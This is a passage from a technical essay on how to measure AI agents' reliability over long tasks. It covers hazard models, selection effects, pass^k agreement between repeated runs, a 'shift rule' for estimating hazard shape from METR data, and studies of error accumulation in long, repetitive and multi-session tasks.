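Errors in task length make the success curve shallower, which lowers β and κ even if every task has a constant hazard. In an analysis that METR (2026) published in March, Barry estimated that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of guessed lengths are within a factor of 4. A task recorded as one hour may take twenty minutes or three hours.

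Barry's tentative correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and increase their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both figures are very uncertain, and for the 50% horizons he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. For Opus 4.6, the central estimates would raise β from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Those figures imply a β of at least 0.9, so much of the shallow slope of the model's original curve comes from occasional failures on these short tasks. An early peak in the hazard could cause such failures, but so could a few tasks with unclear instructions.

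Barry also compared METR's curve with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull curve, by predicting each model's results on groups of related tasks that he had left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's. A log-logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, probably because estimating a slope for each model adds more noise than information. Small differences in κ between models, or between models and people, therefore deserve little weight. The comparison left out statistical models in which a task's difficulty for an AI need not depend only on how long it takes people, because Barry had not yet explored them enough to present results.

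Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted two models of that kind to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Both let difficulty follow any non-decreasing curve in human time, and let single tasks and groups of related tasks deviate from that curve. Estimated difficulty rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. In predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, both had better average scores than a log-logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve measures. The largest gains were for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

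This result probably means that METR's two-minute and thirty-minute tasks happen to be about equally hard for AI models, in which case the shape of the curve in this range reflects which tasks are in the suite. Reading it as a hazard is much less plausible, because an agent that reached minute 2 would then have almost no risk of failing until minute 30, when the risk would return. The same caution applies to the smoother decline elsewhere, even though it doesn't look odd enough to raise suspicion.

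Nguyen and Fithian also found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, that figure would be about 60%. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a given model, unless something else makes repeated attempts turn out alike. This is evidence against an agent like the settling one, for which all tasks are equally hard, but it doesn't distinguish the steady agent from the tiring one.

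Zhao also cites an October 2026 preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, which argues that the rival accounts describe different levels of the same data, because the hazard can be constant within a task while the curve for the whole suite is log-logistic. According to Mahendrakar, the choice between the accounts barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. In Ord's figures, for example, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic value, and METR's data can't show which is right.

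### Using known differences between tasks

Sometimes an analyst has recorded a characteristic of each task besides its length. This characteristic, called a *covariate*, can provide information that a single success curve lacks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have clear instructions and half have vague ones, and that vague instructions double the hazard throughout the task. Suppose also that the success curve for clear tasks is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/50).

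A settling agent would complete 25% of vague tasks at 50 minutes and 4% at 200 minutes, while a steady agent would complete 33% and 11%. The steady agent does better because the vague tasks with high hazards fail very early, which leaves unusually easy ones. The hazard on vague tasks stays at twice the hazard on clear ones for the settling agent, but for the steady agent the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33 by minute 50 and 1.11 by minute 200. A shrinking hazard ratio between two known groups is therefore a possible sign of selection.

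Economists call the problem true versus spurious duration dependence. Zhao credits Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder (1982) and James Heckman and Burton Singer (1984) with showing how covariates can resolve it when each unit fails only once. Their method requires the covariate to multiply the hazard by the same factor at every moment, and the hidden frailty to be unrelated to the covariate. Elbers and Ridder also require frailty to have a finite mean, while Heckman and Singer instead restrict the tail of its distribution.

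The comparison depends heavily on these conditions. For example, a settling agent might have a hazard of 1/(25 + t) on vague tasks. This is twice the hazard on clear tasks at the start, but the gap narrows as the agent works out what the instructions mean. The agent completes 33% of vague tasks at fifty minutes and 11% at 200, the same as the steady agent. The comparison therefore shows selection only if it is already known that vague instructions are equally harmful early and late in a task.

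The restriction on frailty can by itself determine whether we conclude that an agent is settling or steady. Suppose the results on clear tasks follow a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, as in Hamilton's fits, and the hazard on vague tasks is 1.52 times as high at every length. A settling agent with k = 0.6 would produce both curves if vague instructions multiplied its hazard by 1.52. A steady agent would produce the same curves if vague instructions doubled its hazard (2^0.6 = 1.52) and its frailty followed a *positive stable distribution*, which has an infinite mean.

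An analyst who assumes that frailty has a finite mean, such as by choosing a gamma distribution, rules out the steady agent before looking at the data and will report a falling hazard within tasks. An analyst who assumes stable frailty could report a constant hazard. An infinite mean is plausible because it requires only enough tasks that the agent has almost no chance of completing, and the evidence on repeated attempts suggests that such tasks are common. If replacing the gamma distribution with a stable one changes the direction of the estimated trend, the data have not determined that direction.

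### A survival model of agents that wait

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (September 2026), by Igor Bogdanov, Olga Manakina and Chung-Horng Lung, uses covariates to analyze a large set of runs. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of twenty steps, which represent minutes, the agent waits or eats. Eating ends the run and counts as the failure, and runs that last all twenty steps are censored.

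The experiment tested eight language models under 64 combinations of conditions. Some prompts gave the agent a persona (such as a child, an adult or a senior) or told it that it craved marshmallows. Other conditions varied whether agents could see what their peers did and whether they had to question themselves before deciding.

Of the 84,540 runs, 17.6% ended in failure. The pooled hazard was 6.2% in the first minute and must have averaged about 0.7% per step afterwards to match the final total. The pool mixes very unequal groups. The odds of eating at any step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. The researchers classified the reasoning behind 4,545 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but only 15 by GPT-4o mini. Once the most impulsive combinations of model and persona drop out, the remaining pool is bound to have a lower hazard.

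The regression in the study deals with part of this. It estimates

log(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ,

where h is the probability of eating at step t for a run that has not eaten yet, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, X lists the model and the experimental conditions, and β here contains their effects. Because each step has its own baseline, the regression doesn't force the hazard into a Weibull or any other shape. It also compares runs within the same model and conditions, so the known differences between groups no longer distort the time pattern if their effects are the same at every step.

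That last condition doesn't hold in these data. Bogdanov and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have a nearly flat hazard, Gemini has an early peak, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small have an early peak and a second rise between minutes 14 and 19. A single set of baselines averages over these patterns. Removing the personas from the prompts suppressed the early peak and flattened the hazard. This could be because personas create a group of fragile runs that fail quickly and drop out of the sample, or because they raise the risk of every run for only the first few minutes. Letting the effect of a persona vary by step would help describe the pattern.

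The regression has no frailty term, so α_t absorbs any hidden differences between runs with the same model and conditions. A falling baseline could therefore reflect selection. The paper describes a selection effect elsewhere in the same data, where the average share of peers that surviving agents have seen eating can decrease over time because agents that see many peers eat are more likely to eat and leave the pool. It does not apply the same reasoning to the hazard.

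The design allows a better test than the regression. The runs fall into 512 combinations of model and conditions, averaging about 165 runs each. Runs within a combination start with the same prompt, so they have no lasting differences before the first decision. If the hazard within a combination drops between the first and second steps by more than chance would explain, the drop is a change that happened within runs after they started. This argument fails for later steps, because by then runs differ in what they have written and, in some conditions, in what they have seen other agents do.

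The second rise for Llama and Devstral can be interpreted without a frailty term, because selection can only lower a pooled hazard. If the rise is larger than chance would produce, some of those runs became more likely to give in towards the end. Adding a frailty term would let the effects of the personas help to estimate hidden differences between runs, but only by assuming that a persona multiplies the odds of eating by the same factor at every step. The different hazard patterns of the eight models are a reason to doubt that assumption.

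## Using repeated runs of the same task

The settling, steady and tiring agents all complete half of their fifty-minute tasks, so one attempt at each task cannot distinguish them, but a second attempt can. The settling agent has a 50% chance on every fifty-minute task, so it succeeds twice on a quarter of them. The steady agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. If its first attempt succeeds, the task is probably one of the easier ones, and the second attempt succeeds two times in three. It therefore succeeds twice on a third of its tasks. An *all-or-nothing agent*, which always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, succeeds twice on half of all tasks.

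Let p be an agent's chance of success on one task. The average of p over all tasks is the success rate of single attempts, and the average of p² is the share of tasks on which two separate attempts both succeed. The two are linked by

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p.

For the steady agent, this becomes 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/12. One attempt per task gives only the average of p, but two also give its variance, which measures how much tasks of the same length differ for that agent.

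### Agreement between runs of a task

*Pass^k* is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. (This k is unrelated to the shape k of a hazard.) *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that program business software, uses the standard estimate. For pass^2, this is the fraction of all pairs of a task's runs in which both runs succeeded. With four successes in five runs, both runs succeeded in 6 of the 10 pairs, so the estimate is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is too high because it also pairs each successful run with itself.

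*ORAgentBench* (2026), a collection of planning and optimisation problems, reports results from three runs per task. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 39.6% of its runs on the 32 easy tasks. If every task had that same chance of success, the agent would be expected to solve about two tasks all three times and about 25 at least once. It solved seven all three times and 18 at least once. On the 34 hard tasks, it succeeded in 13.7% of runs and solved one task all three times, compared with an expected 0.09 if the tasks were equally difficult. This excess could be due to chance, since the probability of at least one such task would still be about one in twelve.

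In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied between runs on only 35. If all the tasks had been equally hard, about 23 would have gone unsolved in all eight runs and none would have been solved every time. The paper's estimate of within-task variation implies a pass^2 (the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed) of about 14%. It would be 4% if the tasks were equally hard and 19.5% if the agent always or never solved each task.

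Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose the gap between pass^k and the k-th power of the single-run success rate as a quick diagnostic. They prove that if runs share a hidden condition and are otherwise independent, the gap is never negative, and that for two or more runs it is zero only if the condition doesn't affect the chance of success. In their opening example, a refund agent succeeds in 72% of single attempts. It would succeed five times in a row 19% of the time if all its tasks were alike, and 72% of the time if it always solved some tasks and never the others.

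Runs can share conditions other than the difficulty of the task, and these could also make them agree. Tran-Truong and Le mention a common prompt template and the state of a cache. They checked the inequalities in simulations and left raw runs from established benchmarks to later work. The size of the gap also depends on the success rate, since an agent that passes 99% of its attempts can have almost no gap. A larger gap for one agent than for another therefore doesn't prove that its tasks vary more in difficulty.

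Some published scores can be converted to pass^2, which is the average of p² across tasks, where p is a task's success rate. Princeton scores a task's outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded, so the score is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4(p − p²), the average of p² can be calculated from an agent's average score and its accuracy. One of the 15 agents has an accuracy of 50.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.55, which gives a pass^2 of about 0.39, compared with about 0.25 if all tasks were equally hard. The true value is probably a little lower than 0.39, because having only a few runs per task exaggerates agreement. The conversion may not work for older scores, because Princeton's original formula gave 0 to every task whose runs disagreed at all.

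Adding runs sharpens the estimate for each task without adding tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each:

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M.

For the steady agent at fifty minutes, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/(6N). With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for one run per task and 3.4 points for five, and it approaches 2.9 points as the number of runs grows. The remaining error reflects the choice of tasks, since another hundred might be easier or harder. BC-Bench calculates its confidence interval by resampling its five rounds of runs, so the interval covers only run-to-run variation on its own tasks.

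### The shift rule

Agreement between runs can also reveal whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Take one task on which the agent has a constant hazard λ. It passes two fifty-minute attempts with probability

e^(−50λ) × e^(−50λ) = e^(−100λ),

which is also its chance of passing one attempt at a hundred-minute task with the same λ. Since this holds for every λ, it holds for the average over all tasks. Pass^2 at fifty minutes therefore equals the single-run success rate at 100 minutes, which on the steady agent's curve is 1/3.

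If the hazard rises during a task, the second 50 minutes of a 100-minute attempt are riskier than the first, so a single attempt builds up as much risk as two 50-minute attempts before it reaches minute 100. If the hazard falls, a single attempt needs more than 100 minutes to do so.

In Zhao's model, where a task with frailty Z has the success probability p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k), this becomes an exact rule. Squaring p doubles the exponent, and one can absorb the 2 into the task length:

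p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

Averaging both sides over all tasks gives

pass^2 at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The pass^2 curve at any task length equals the single-run curve at 2^(1/k) times that length. On an axis where each unit is a doubling of length, the pass^2 curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k. The derivation's only assumption about frailty is that it varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones.

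The table applies this reasoning to four agents whose single-run success rate at fifty minutes is 50%. The first three share the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/50), and the last can have any curve through the same point.

| Agent | Hazard within each task | Pass^2 at 50 minutes | Length at which one attempt is equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | falls | 25% | 150 minutes |
| Steady | constant (k = 1) | 33% | 100 minutes |
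| Tiring | rises (k = 2) | 41% | 71 minutes |
| All-or-nothing | none to speak of | 50% | 50 minutes |

Zhao's model does not cover the settling agent, but the reasoning about accumulated risk still applies. The agent's accumulated risk by minute t is ln(1 + t/50), so it doubles between minutes 50 and 150.

The rule has two further implications that an analyst can check. Pass^3 at a given task length must equal the single-run success rate at 3^(1/k) times that length, with the same k. The outcomes of repeated runs must also be more strongly correlated on long tasks than on short ones. For the steady agent, the correlation between two runs of a task is 0.14 at 10 minutes, 0.33 at 50 minutes and 0.44 at 200 minutes.

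Nguyen and Fithian's second model instead uses one correlation between repeated runs for all task lengths. This gives less weight to tasks with many runs, because those runs partly duplicate each other. Zhao points out that this correlation applies after accounting for a task's estimated difficulty, so the rising correlation in his model doesn't contradict theirs.

### Estimating the shape

Zhao's estimator quantifies the shift. It first fits a logistic curve that predicts the share of successful runs on each task from the task's length, measured in doublings. This gives an intercept and a slope γ, which is negative because success declines with length. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large families of related tasks.

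The second step replaces each task's success rate with the share of its pairs of runs in which both succeeded. It then fits another logistic curve with the slope fixed at γ and records the change in the intercept, δ. The third step estimates 1/k as δ/γ.

For the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/50), γ is −0.693. At fifty minutes, the log-odds of a single success are 0. If pass^2 there is 1/3, its log-odds are −0.693, so the estimate of 1/k is 1 and the hazard is constant. If pass^2 is 0.414, its log-odds are −0.347, so the estimate is 0.5 and k is 2. An estimate above 1 would suggest a falling hazard.

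Zhao also proves a version without the Weibull form, which allows any pattern of hazard over time as long as all tasks share that pattern, scaled by each task's frailty. The average hazard up to minute t is the risk accumulated by then, divided by t. If this average never rises, doubling the accumulated risk takes at least twice the time, so the shift is at least 1 at every length. If the single-run curve is also log-logistic, the estimate δ/γ must be at least 1, apart from sampling error. A confidence interval entirely below 1 is therefore evidence against a hazard that is constant or falls throughout.

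An estimate above 1 would not prove that the average hazard never rises, because the shift can be below 1 at some lengths and above 1 at others, and the estimator combines them into one number. The estimate also still relies on the log-logistic assumption. Zhao tried a more flexible single-run curve, but its intervals were too wide to be informative.

### METR's repeated runs

METR has published the outcomes of individual runs in two releases, the first with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs and the second with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Zhao analysed every AI model that had attempted at least 60 tasks two or more times each, 33 models in the first release and 20 in the second. He computed confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related tasks 1,000 times. He classed models with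 a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes as frontier, five in the first release and ten in the second.

Zhao repeated the analysis under many variations, such as leaving out short tasks or weighting all tasks equally. He does not count variations that select tasks by their outcomes as evidence. The rest produced 626 usable intervals from all pairs of runs and 43 from pairs in different batches or on different days. None of these intervals lies entirely above 1, so none shows a falling hazard. The intervals share much of their data, and Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard rather than evidence against one.

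Runs that start close together may share an infrastructure fault, so for frontier models Zhao grouped runs that started less than an hour apart and compared only pairs of runs from different groups. The table shows the frontier models with enough such pairs.

| Release | AI model | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | o4-mini | 0.375 | 0.198 to 0.762 |
| First | o3 | 0.388 | 0.172 to 0.763 |
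| First | GPT-5 | 0.304 | 0.124 to 0.535 |
| First | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.162 to 0.788 |
| First | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.243 | 0.030 to 0.608 |
| Second | Claude 4 Opus | 0.673 | 0.368 to 1.189 |
| Second | o3 | 0.462 | 0.214 to 0.880 |
| Second | GPT-5 | 0.446 | 0.226 to 0.818 |
| Second | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.517 | 0.272 to 0.966 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.570 | 0.275 to 1.052 |

All five intervals in the first release and three of the five in the second lie below 1. Under Zhao's assumptions, these eight results reject the hypothesis that the hazard never rises. For o3 and GPT-5 in the first release, the single-run curve already suggested a rising hazard because its slope β was above 1, so repeated runs add the most information for the other three.

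Zhao did not correct for the number of intervals. In a few simulated examples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 95% of the time. The pass^3 check also raises some doubt. In the second release, estimates of k from pass^2 and pass^3 differed significantly for 5 of 20 models, where chance would produce about one, but only one of the five is a frontier model. In the first release, the estimates differed significantly for 3 of 31 models.

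The source of the human times makes a bigger difference. METR timed people on most tasks but used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in the second release. Across all tasks in that release, nine of the ten frontier intervals lay below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks with timed human attempts, none did. With the same restriction, three of the five intervals in the first release still lay below 1.

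The wider intervals that come from having fewer tasks are probably only part of the explanation. The median estimate of 1/k across models in the second release was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times (the last from 13 models instead of 20). If lost precision were the only problem, the two subsets should scatter around 0.66, but both medians are closer to 1. Combining two kinds of task may have created some of the apparent rise in the hazard. Zhao suggests a changing task mix and errors in the times as possible causes, but could not identify either as the cause.

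Zhao also reports results from an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, who fitted pass^4 curves to the same two releases. In the first release, the single-run horizon was on average 2.33 times the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. In the second, it was 2.39 times that length. The shift rule gives a ratio of 4^(1/k), which is 4 under a constant hazard. The observed ratios correspond to k of about 1.6.

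Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratio as a reliability gap and doesn't use it to study hazards. This interpretation is useful for choosing which tasks to give an agent, regardless of how the hazard changes, because it shows how much shorter tasks must be if the agent has to succeed four times in a row. It is weaker support for Zhao's conclusion because it comes from the same runs.

Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. He says he checked the proofs and results himself. The shift rule takes two lines of algebra that any reader can verify. The intervals deserve more caution until someone else reproduces them, because they depend on a long series of choices in the code, which Zhao has published.

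### What can break the estimate

The shift rule assumes that runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If something else makes them agree, pass^2 is too high, the estimate of 1/k is too low, and a constant hazard can look like a rising one. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 between runs reduces the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37. Changes over time have the opposite effect. If a provider improves a model between batches, an early run and a late run of the same task have different chances of success, which lowers their agreement and can hide a rising hazard.

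To see whether correlation could explain the frontier results, Zhao compared pairs of runs in the same batch with pairs in different batches. In the second release, leftover correlation would have to be at least 0.26 to bring any frontier model's estimate up to 1, but the 95% interval for the extra correlation within batches ends at 0.07. In the first release, the required correlation is at least 0.57 and the interval extends to 0.82, so the test can't exclude this explanation. The test also has low power, detecting a true extra correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. The comparison of runs from different batches therefore matters more than the one that uses all pairs, though it doesn't account for a cause that persists from batch to batch.

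Selective reruns can also distort the estimate, because the analysis includes only tasks with at least two runs. Suppose the hazard is constant, so that 1/k is 1. If a task's chance of inclusion equals its chance of failure, perhaps because engineers rerun failed tasks, the estimate of 1/k would be 1.14. If the chance of inclusion equals the chance of success, the estimate would be 1.73. Both errors make a constant hazard look like a falling one, though Zhao's theory doesn't determine the direction of the error in general.

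Analysts can introduce a similar error when they clean the data. They may drop tasks that every AI model solves, or that none does, because these seem uninformative about differences between models. Repeated runs agree on these tasks, so dropping them raises the estimate of 1/k, from 1 to 1.69 in Zhao's example with a constant hazard.

The task mix matters because the rule compares pass^2 at one length with single runs at a greater length. If most short tasks come from one collection and most long ones from another, the shift includes the difference between the collections. In two examples where the true value is 0.5, a changing mix produces estimates of 0.70 and 0.32. An analyst can run the estimate separately for each collection, but each estimate then uses fewer tasks.

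The effect of errors in human times depends on how they arise. If the recorded time is the true time plus noise, as when METR happens to recruit a slow engineer, the noise stretches the shift and makes 1/k too large, by 6% and 11% in Zhao's examples. Correcting for this would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. A rough correction lowers the median frontier estimate of 1/k in the second release from 0.52 to 0.43.

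True times may instead scatter around the recorded one, as when an expert assigns "two hours" to a group of tasks that take from one to four hours. In that case the shift stays the same and the correction overshoots. We can't tell from the run outcomes which kind of error dominates, and METR's data probably contain both.

### Reading a shape above 1

Even if the estimates are right, a rising hazard is only one interpretation of them. GPT-5's estimate of 0.304 in the first release corresponds to k of about 3.3. Taken literally, that means its hazard at minute 100 of a task would be roughly 200 times its hazard at minute 10. The upper end of the interval still implies a sevenfold rise. Compounding errors could raise the hazard, but a 200-fold rise is hard to believe.

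The all-or-nothing agent suggests another explanation for a high k. It has the knowledge for some tasks and lacks it for others, and its risk doesn't change during an attempt. Yet its pass^2 curve coincides with its single-run curve, so the estimate of 1/k is 0, which in Zhao's model means the steepest possible rise in the hazard. An agent close to this pattern will produce a high k whether or not it makes more mistakes late in a task.

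Zhao accepts that k above 1 may mean only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows more than proportionally with human time. Ruling this out requires the prefix assumption, which METR's data can't test. But neither reading supports the claim that hazards fall within tasks.

### Differences between runs of one task

Pass-or-fail results can't show how an agent's runs differ, even if the agent attempts tasks of many lengths. Suppose an agent draws a new hazard at the start of each run, from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02 per minute, and keeps it until the run ends. Some of its runs are robust and others fragile, whichever task they attempt. It passes a task of length t minutes with probability 1/(1 + t/50), so it passes a fifty-minute task half the time. Two attempts at that task both succeed a quarter of the time, as they would if its runs were identical and had the same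 pass rate.

These figures are identical to the settling agent's, and even a hundred attempts per task would not distinguish the two agents. The settling agent's runs are all alike and become safer as they go on, while this agent's runs differ from one another at the start and each stays equally safe throughout. The steady agent draws from the same distribution, but once per task instead of once per run, so its repeated attempts agree.

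In a shop simulation, the world seed takes the place of the task. If the chance that two runs in the same world both survive to day 100 is higher than the square of the overall survival rate, some worlds are more dangerous than others. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption, because researchers observe each run day by day and the same worlds supply the figures for day 50 and day 100. It needs many worlds, but CEO Arena and KiranaBench used only three each.

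Zhao's "within-task" hazard is therefore still pooled over all the runs of a task. Selection can only lower this hazard, so if it really rises in the frontier results, those results are evidence that some individual runs deteriorate. If it fell, more attempts at the same tasks would not show whether runs had improved or fragile ones had dropped out.

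## Checking whether runs improve or deteriorate as they go on

Errors that don't end a run are better evidence of how its risk changed than its failure date, because a run can have many such errors but only one failure date. An agent that manages a shop may read hundreds of delivery notices. If it misreads 2% of them in the first month and 6% in the sixth, that run has probably deteriorated, whatever happened in other runs.

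This comparison is direct evidence only if the early and late notices are equally hard to read. If it averages several runs, every run in the early average must also be in the late one. The slope formula has a variance term because runs leave the pool. If none leave, the slope of the average error rate equals the average slope within runs.

Some studies drop each run at its first error, so their error rates for later steps come only from runs that have had no error so far. This selection can only lower the average error rate, because error-prone runs tend to drop out first. A rise larger than chance would produce therefore still shows deterioration, but a fall could come from improvement or from selection.

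### How a run's own hazard can change

An agent may learn about its environment, for example that one supplier always delivers late. The language model usually doesn't change during a run, so this knowledge has to be in the agent's notes or in the recent history that the model receives at each step. A correct note about delivery times can lower the risk of failure for months.

An agent can also settle into a routine without learning anything new. If it reorders the same twenty products every Monday, it makes fewer decisions that could go wrong than if it chose a new range each week. But a routine may just mean that the agent does less, as in o3-mini's quiet periods in Vending-Bench. Doing less lowers the hazard per day but not per decision.

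In a simulated business, accumulated cash lowers the hazard too. Suppose an agent earns an average of m dollars a day with a standard deviation of s, and fails when its money runs out. If daily profits are independent, the chance that it ever fails from a balance of x is roughly

e^(−2mx/s²).

With m = 5 and s = 50, this chance is 13.5% for an agent with $500. After a hundred average days the agent has $1,000, and the chance is 1.8%. The agent makes the same decisions as before and was no sturdier than other runs at the start, so this *cash cushion* effect is neither learning nor frailty. A new copy of the agent with $1,000 would have the same 1.8% chance.

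Bankruptcy dates can't distinguish learning from the effect of a cash cushion, because both make bankruptcy less likely. Errors that extra cash doesn't prevent, such as orders for products that don't exist, are a better measure of learning. If these errors stay as frequent while bankruptcies become rarer, the cushion is the likelier explanation.

The hazard can also rise within a run as clutter in the agent's notes and history hides what it needs and old errors cause new ones. The later stages of the work may also be harder. Some of the risk comes from outside the agent. *EdgeBench* (2026), which includes runs of 12 hours or more, recorded more interruptions of the service that supplied GPT-5.4, especially after the sixth hour. Counting these as agent failures would make the hazard appear to rise for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions.

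### Error rates in long, repetitive tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that is easy at every step. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. In each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so all 100 runs of each model stay in the average. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

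Sinha and colleagues then separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the history that the model saw. When they removed all errors from it, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When they put errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the large models. The researchers chose the error rates, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result. A study that stopped each run at its first error would have missed the effect of earlier errors, because all the remaining runs would have had clean histories.

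Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the history contained. Many current agents use reasoning models, so this kind of deterioration may matter less for them. But an agent that runs a shop still relies on its own records, and a wrong delivery date in them can mislead even a model that reasons well.

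In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to give the number of records processed so far, add two numbers, and identify whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times and scored the three parts separately.

Errors in recognising repeated codes became more common as the runs went on. Counting only each run's first such error, the rate rose sixfold, from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. Seven of the 20 runs had made their first error by step 200, and only one reached the end without any. This measure may hide part of the rise, because runs leave the count after their first error and the error-prone runs left first. Counting every error in all 20 runs, the rate rose about ninefold, but that count includes errors that earlier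 errors may have caused.

Part of the rise comes from the task getting harder, because repeats after 150 or 300 steps could only occur late in a run. Among codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so there was no sign of deterioration. However, it wrongly called a new code a repeat once in 3,860 new-code steps before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Both counts come from the same sub-task in the same 20 runs. Serval suggests that stored codes may interfere with one another as they accumulate.

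Counting records did not deteriorate, with no errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count was wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, he changed one of the model's earlier counts to ten more than the true value, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When he repeated the true count before each later message, all 20 returned to the correct count, usually within one step. The reminder came from an experimenter who knew the answer, so this does not show that an agent could maintain such a reminder itself.

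Some data in the same paper could look like improvement. With the larger Qwen3-32B, five of 20 runs made their first error of any kind within 25 steps, and six made none in 400. The hazard was therefore at least 0.010 per step in the first 25 steps and at most 0.004 afterwards. Each run counts only until its first error, so the fall could come entirely from fragile runs dropping out. Serval calls for replication because the contrast with the smaller model was not significant after his strictest correction for multiple tests.

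Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, success would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster on all 19 combinations of model and task. The paper's formula for the success rate at length N is

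e^(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the basic error rate per step and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra step. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, a model would solve 95% of 20-step problems and 58% of 50-step problems. A constant error rate that also gave 95% at 20 steps would give 88% at 50.

Selection can't explain this result, because mixing easy and hard problems makes a success curve shallower. But Hou and colleagues posed separate problems at each length and did not follow any answer from beginning to end. A 50-letter string may be harder from its first letter, perhaps because the model has to keep track of more letters. The result shows that long problems have a higher error rate per step, but not that the rate rises as the model works through one. *Staying on Task* (2026) has the same limitation. Its best model's accuracy fell from 0.909 with 4,000 tokens of text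 to 0.554 with 128,000.

Other studies find that errors come in clusters, which is weaker evidence of deterioration. In programming tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. This gap could arise even if no error influenced another. If 6% of runs made errors on 55% of their steps and the rest made errors on 1.3%, an error would follow an error about 40% of the time and a correct step about 3% of the time, because most errors would come from the bad runs. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that task difficulty may explain part of such associations, since these errors, unlike those in Sinha and colleagues' study, were not assigned at random.

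*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that first errors occur early and that accuracy per step never recovers afterwards. But many first errors would occur early even if the chance of a first error were the same at every step, as with the decisive errors in command-line tasks. Accuracy before the first error is 100% by definition, so some drop after it is inevitable.

### Memory over many sessions

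*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for agents whose memory has to last across many separate conversations. It includes more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. In the main experiments, a program generates 50 sessions in advance and the agent's memory system stores them. At ten points from session 8 to session 50, the agent answers a fixed set of questions whose answers it should know. A wrong answer doesn't end the run or affect later sessions, so every run stays in the data throughout and is compared with its own earlier results.

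Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such an agent can age:

- *Compression* is the loss of details when the memory system summarises or rewrites its notes.
- *Interference* means that a fact is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out.
- *Revision* errors occur when a value has changed and the agent gives the old one.
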